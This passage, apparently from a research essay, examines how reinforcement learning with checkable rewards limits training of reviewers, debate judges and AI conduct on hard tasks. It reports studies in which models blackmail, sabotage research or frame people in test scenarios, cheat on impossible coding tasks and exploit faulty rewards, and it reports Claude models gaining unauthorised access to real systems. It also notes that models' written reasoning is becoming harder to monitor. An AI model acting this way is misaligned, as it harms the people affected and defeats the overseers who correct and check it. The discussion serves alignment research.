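The average more than doubles, although the reviewer has learned nothing about false assumptions. If it misses the assumption in all eight reviews of a document, every advantage is zero. False assumptions make up 45% of the errors it misses after training, up from 16% before.

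Developers need to include some documents without errors when they train a reviewer, or it could earn rewards by objecting to everything. But if the reviewer can't distinguish a false assumption from a sound one, rewarding it for approving error-free documents also teaches it to approve faulty ones.

The blind spot matters even more if the reviewer's approval becomes the reward for a second model that writes the documents. Suppose 1% of the writer's attempts are correct, 30% contain only a false assumption and 69% contain an arithmetic slip. The reviewer approves all of the first two kinds and 5% of the third. About 87% of the approved attempts then contain a false assumption, and training makes the writer more likely to produce them. These consequences follow from how GRPO assigns rewards, but none of the experiments here tested them directly.

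Results for trained critics partly fit this picture. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trained a critic to comment on another model's code and used the results of running that code to keep the critic accurate. On 250 programming problems, failures fell in all seven categories of error. The largest relative reductions were 34% for import and interface errors and 28% each for runtime exceptions and for type or numerical errors. The critic also flagged these errors most reliably. But they may be easier to fix, and the improvement in every category is evidence against a complete blind spot at that level of detail. The method needs tests for every training problem, so it couldn't train a critic of pension forecasts.

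*BuggyMLE* (2026) is more encouraging. It plants one, five or ten bugs in machine-learning projects and trains a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to repair them. One bug added random noise to the final predictions without changing the validation scores. The trained agent inspected the code that produced the predictions, while the untrained model kept adjusting to chance variation in the scores. In a project with five bugs, the trained agent found four by reading the code and the fifth after noticing a validation score no better than chance. These are individual examples, but they suggest that RL can teach a model to inspect its work in a way that also catches errors with no visible effects.

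Some systems generate planted errors automatically, and their rewards can steer training away from a reviewer's blind spots. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), one model creates bugs and another repairs them. The bug-maker earns 1 for bugs that the fixer repairs at an intermediate rate, and loses points for bugs that it always or never repairs. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) also penalises both extremes. Between them, its reward for a bug that the fixer solves in a share s of attempts is

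1 − (1 + α)s,

where α is the size of the penalty. With α = 0.5 and eight attempts per bug, a bug that the fixer solves half the time earns the bug-maker about 0.24 on average. A bug that it solves 1% of the time earns about −0.4, because the fixer usually fails all eight attempts. This saves computation, but the bug-maker learns to avoid the errors that the fixer most needs to learn about. The second system does turn failed repairs into new bugs, which may bring some of that material back.

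Checking each step of a solution can recover some of the missing signal. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, 1.2% of solutions are entirely correct, but nearly every attempt contains both right and wrong steps. A step-checker can miss a whole class of wrong steps, and it can check only what the model writes down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

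In a debate, two models argue opposite sides and a judge picks a winner. One side always wins, so the models receive different rewards even on questions neither could answer alone. If the judge picks the correct side in 70% of debates, training favours arguments for the truth. At 50%, wins and losses are unrelated to which side is correct, and below 50%, training favours misleading arguments.

Debate can help when one model points out a flaw that the judge would have missed, but not when neither model finds the flaw. According to *Returning to ARC*, even people who are optimistic about monitoring and control typically expect these methods to fail once humans can't recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen. To find out where debate stops helping, researchers would have to report the judge's accuracy for each level of difficulty, because an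 average could hide the questions on which the judge does no better than chance.

### Does good conduct transfer as well as skill?

An overseer also needs the model to behave well when nobody can check its work. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, outlines a plan that starts with an AI following instructions in safe situations, in the hope that it will also follow them in dangerous ones, where it could successfully go rogue.

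In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how far such training carries over. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned it on different sets of examples.

| Training examples | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations (30 million tokens) | 15% |
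| The same, with better ethical reasoning | 3% |
| More of these reasoned examples (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as 28 times the amount of data that closely resembled the test, even though they were the least like it. The advice-trained model also did best in a broader automated audit. Training directly on similar temptations improved the test score but didn't reduce misconduct in separate audits. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Misconduct was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a final rewrite that brought the responses closer to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

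Good conduct can therefore carry over to quite different situations, especially when the training examples explain the reasons for it. But these experiments varied the situation but not the difficulty of the work. Anyone who reads the transcript can recognise blackmail, whereas it might take an expert to spot that a model has hidden a weak step in a pension forecast, or nobody might be able to. Kutasov and colleagues also say their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

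Other evidence is less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) examined what happens when RLVR follows alignment training. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of stories and articles about well-behaved AIs, and another on the same amount about badly behaved ones. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RLVR on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

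The three copies ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents. The first two behaved about equally well on most conversation tests, and the average differences between all three were not significant on tests of the models as agents. The agent tests come closest to testing conduct on work beyond a model's reach, because they included impossible programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The training did not generally make conduct worse, and scores on all but one of the conversation tests improved during RLVR, although it rewarded only correct answers.

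AI agents can now do some of this alignment work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had them develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods worked on separate tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Public benchmarks can measure these problems, which gave the agents a score to improve. Anthropic cautions that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive RL on other tasks.

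RL on conduct has the same limit as RL on correct answers. If a model behaves badly once in 1,000 attempts, only 0.8% of groups of eight attempts will contain an example to penalise. Training would therefore rarely penalise the behaviour, yet a million uses would still produce about 1,000 incidents. These figures come from a calculation rather than an experiment. Supervised examples could avoid the problem by showing the model the right response directly.

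### Does the limit make AI safer?

The limit might slow the growth of dangerous skills. RLVR can't directly teach an attack that a model never carries out successfully, and in OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, practice on short hacking exercises did not carry over to whole networks. But easier exercises and better pretraining can bring an attack within reach. Whether an attack worked is often easy to check, while proving that a system has no weaknesses is usually much harder. RLVR may therefore improve attack faster than defence, although none of these experiments compared the two.

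The limit might also mean that feedback doesn't shape how a model behaves on the hardest tasks, because every failed attempt earns the same reward, however honest it is. The model's behaviour on these tasks then depends on what it learned elsewhere, which could be good. A strict check at least gives no reward to a persuasive wrong answer. Replacing the check with a judge's score restores feedback but may reward persuasion.

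During cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were deliberately run without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. The incidents give some reason for concern because they fit the idea that models can behave badly on hard tasks, but they don't establish that missing feedback was the cause.

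Researchers could test this directly by training a model on both skill and conduct up to a certain level of difficulty, then offering it the same temptation to misbehave on progressively harder tasks. They would know the answers, but the people or models overseeing the work would not. If misconduct rose with difficulty, good behaviour on checkable tasks would be a poor guide to behaviour on the pension analysis.
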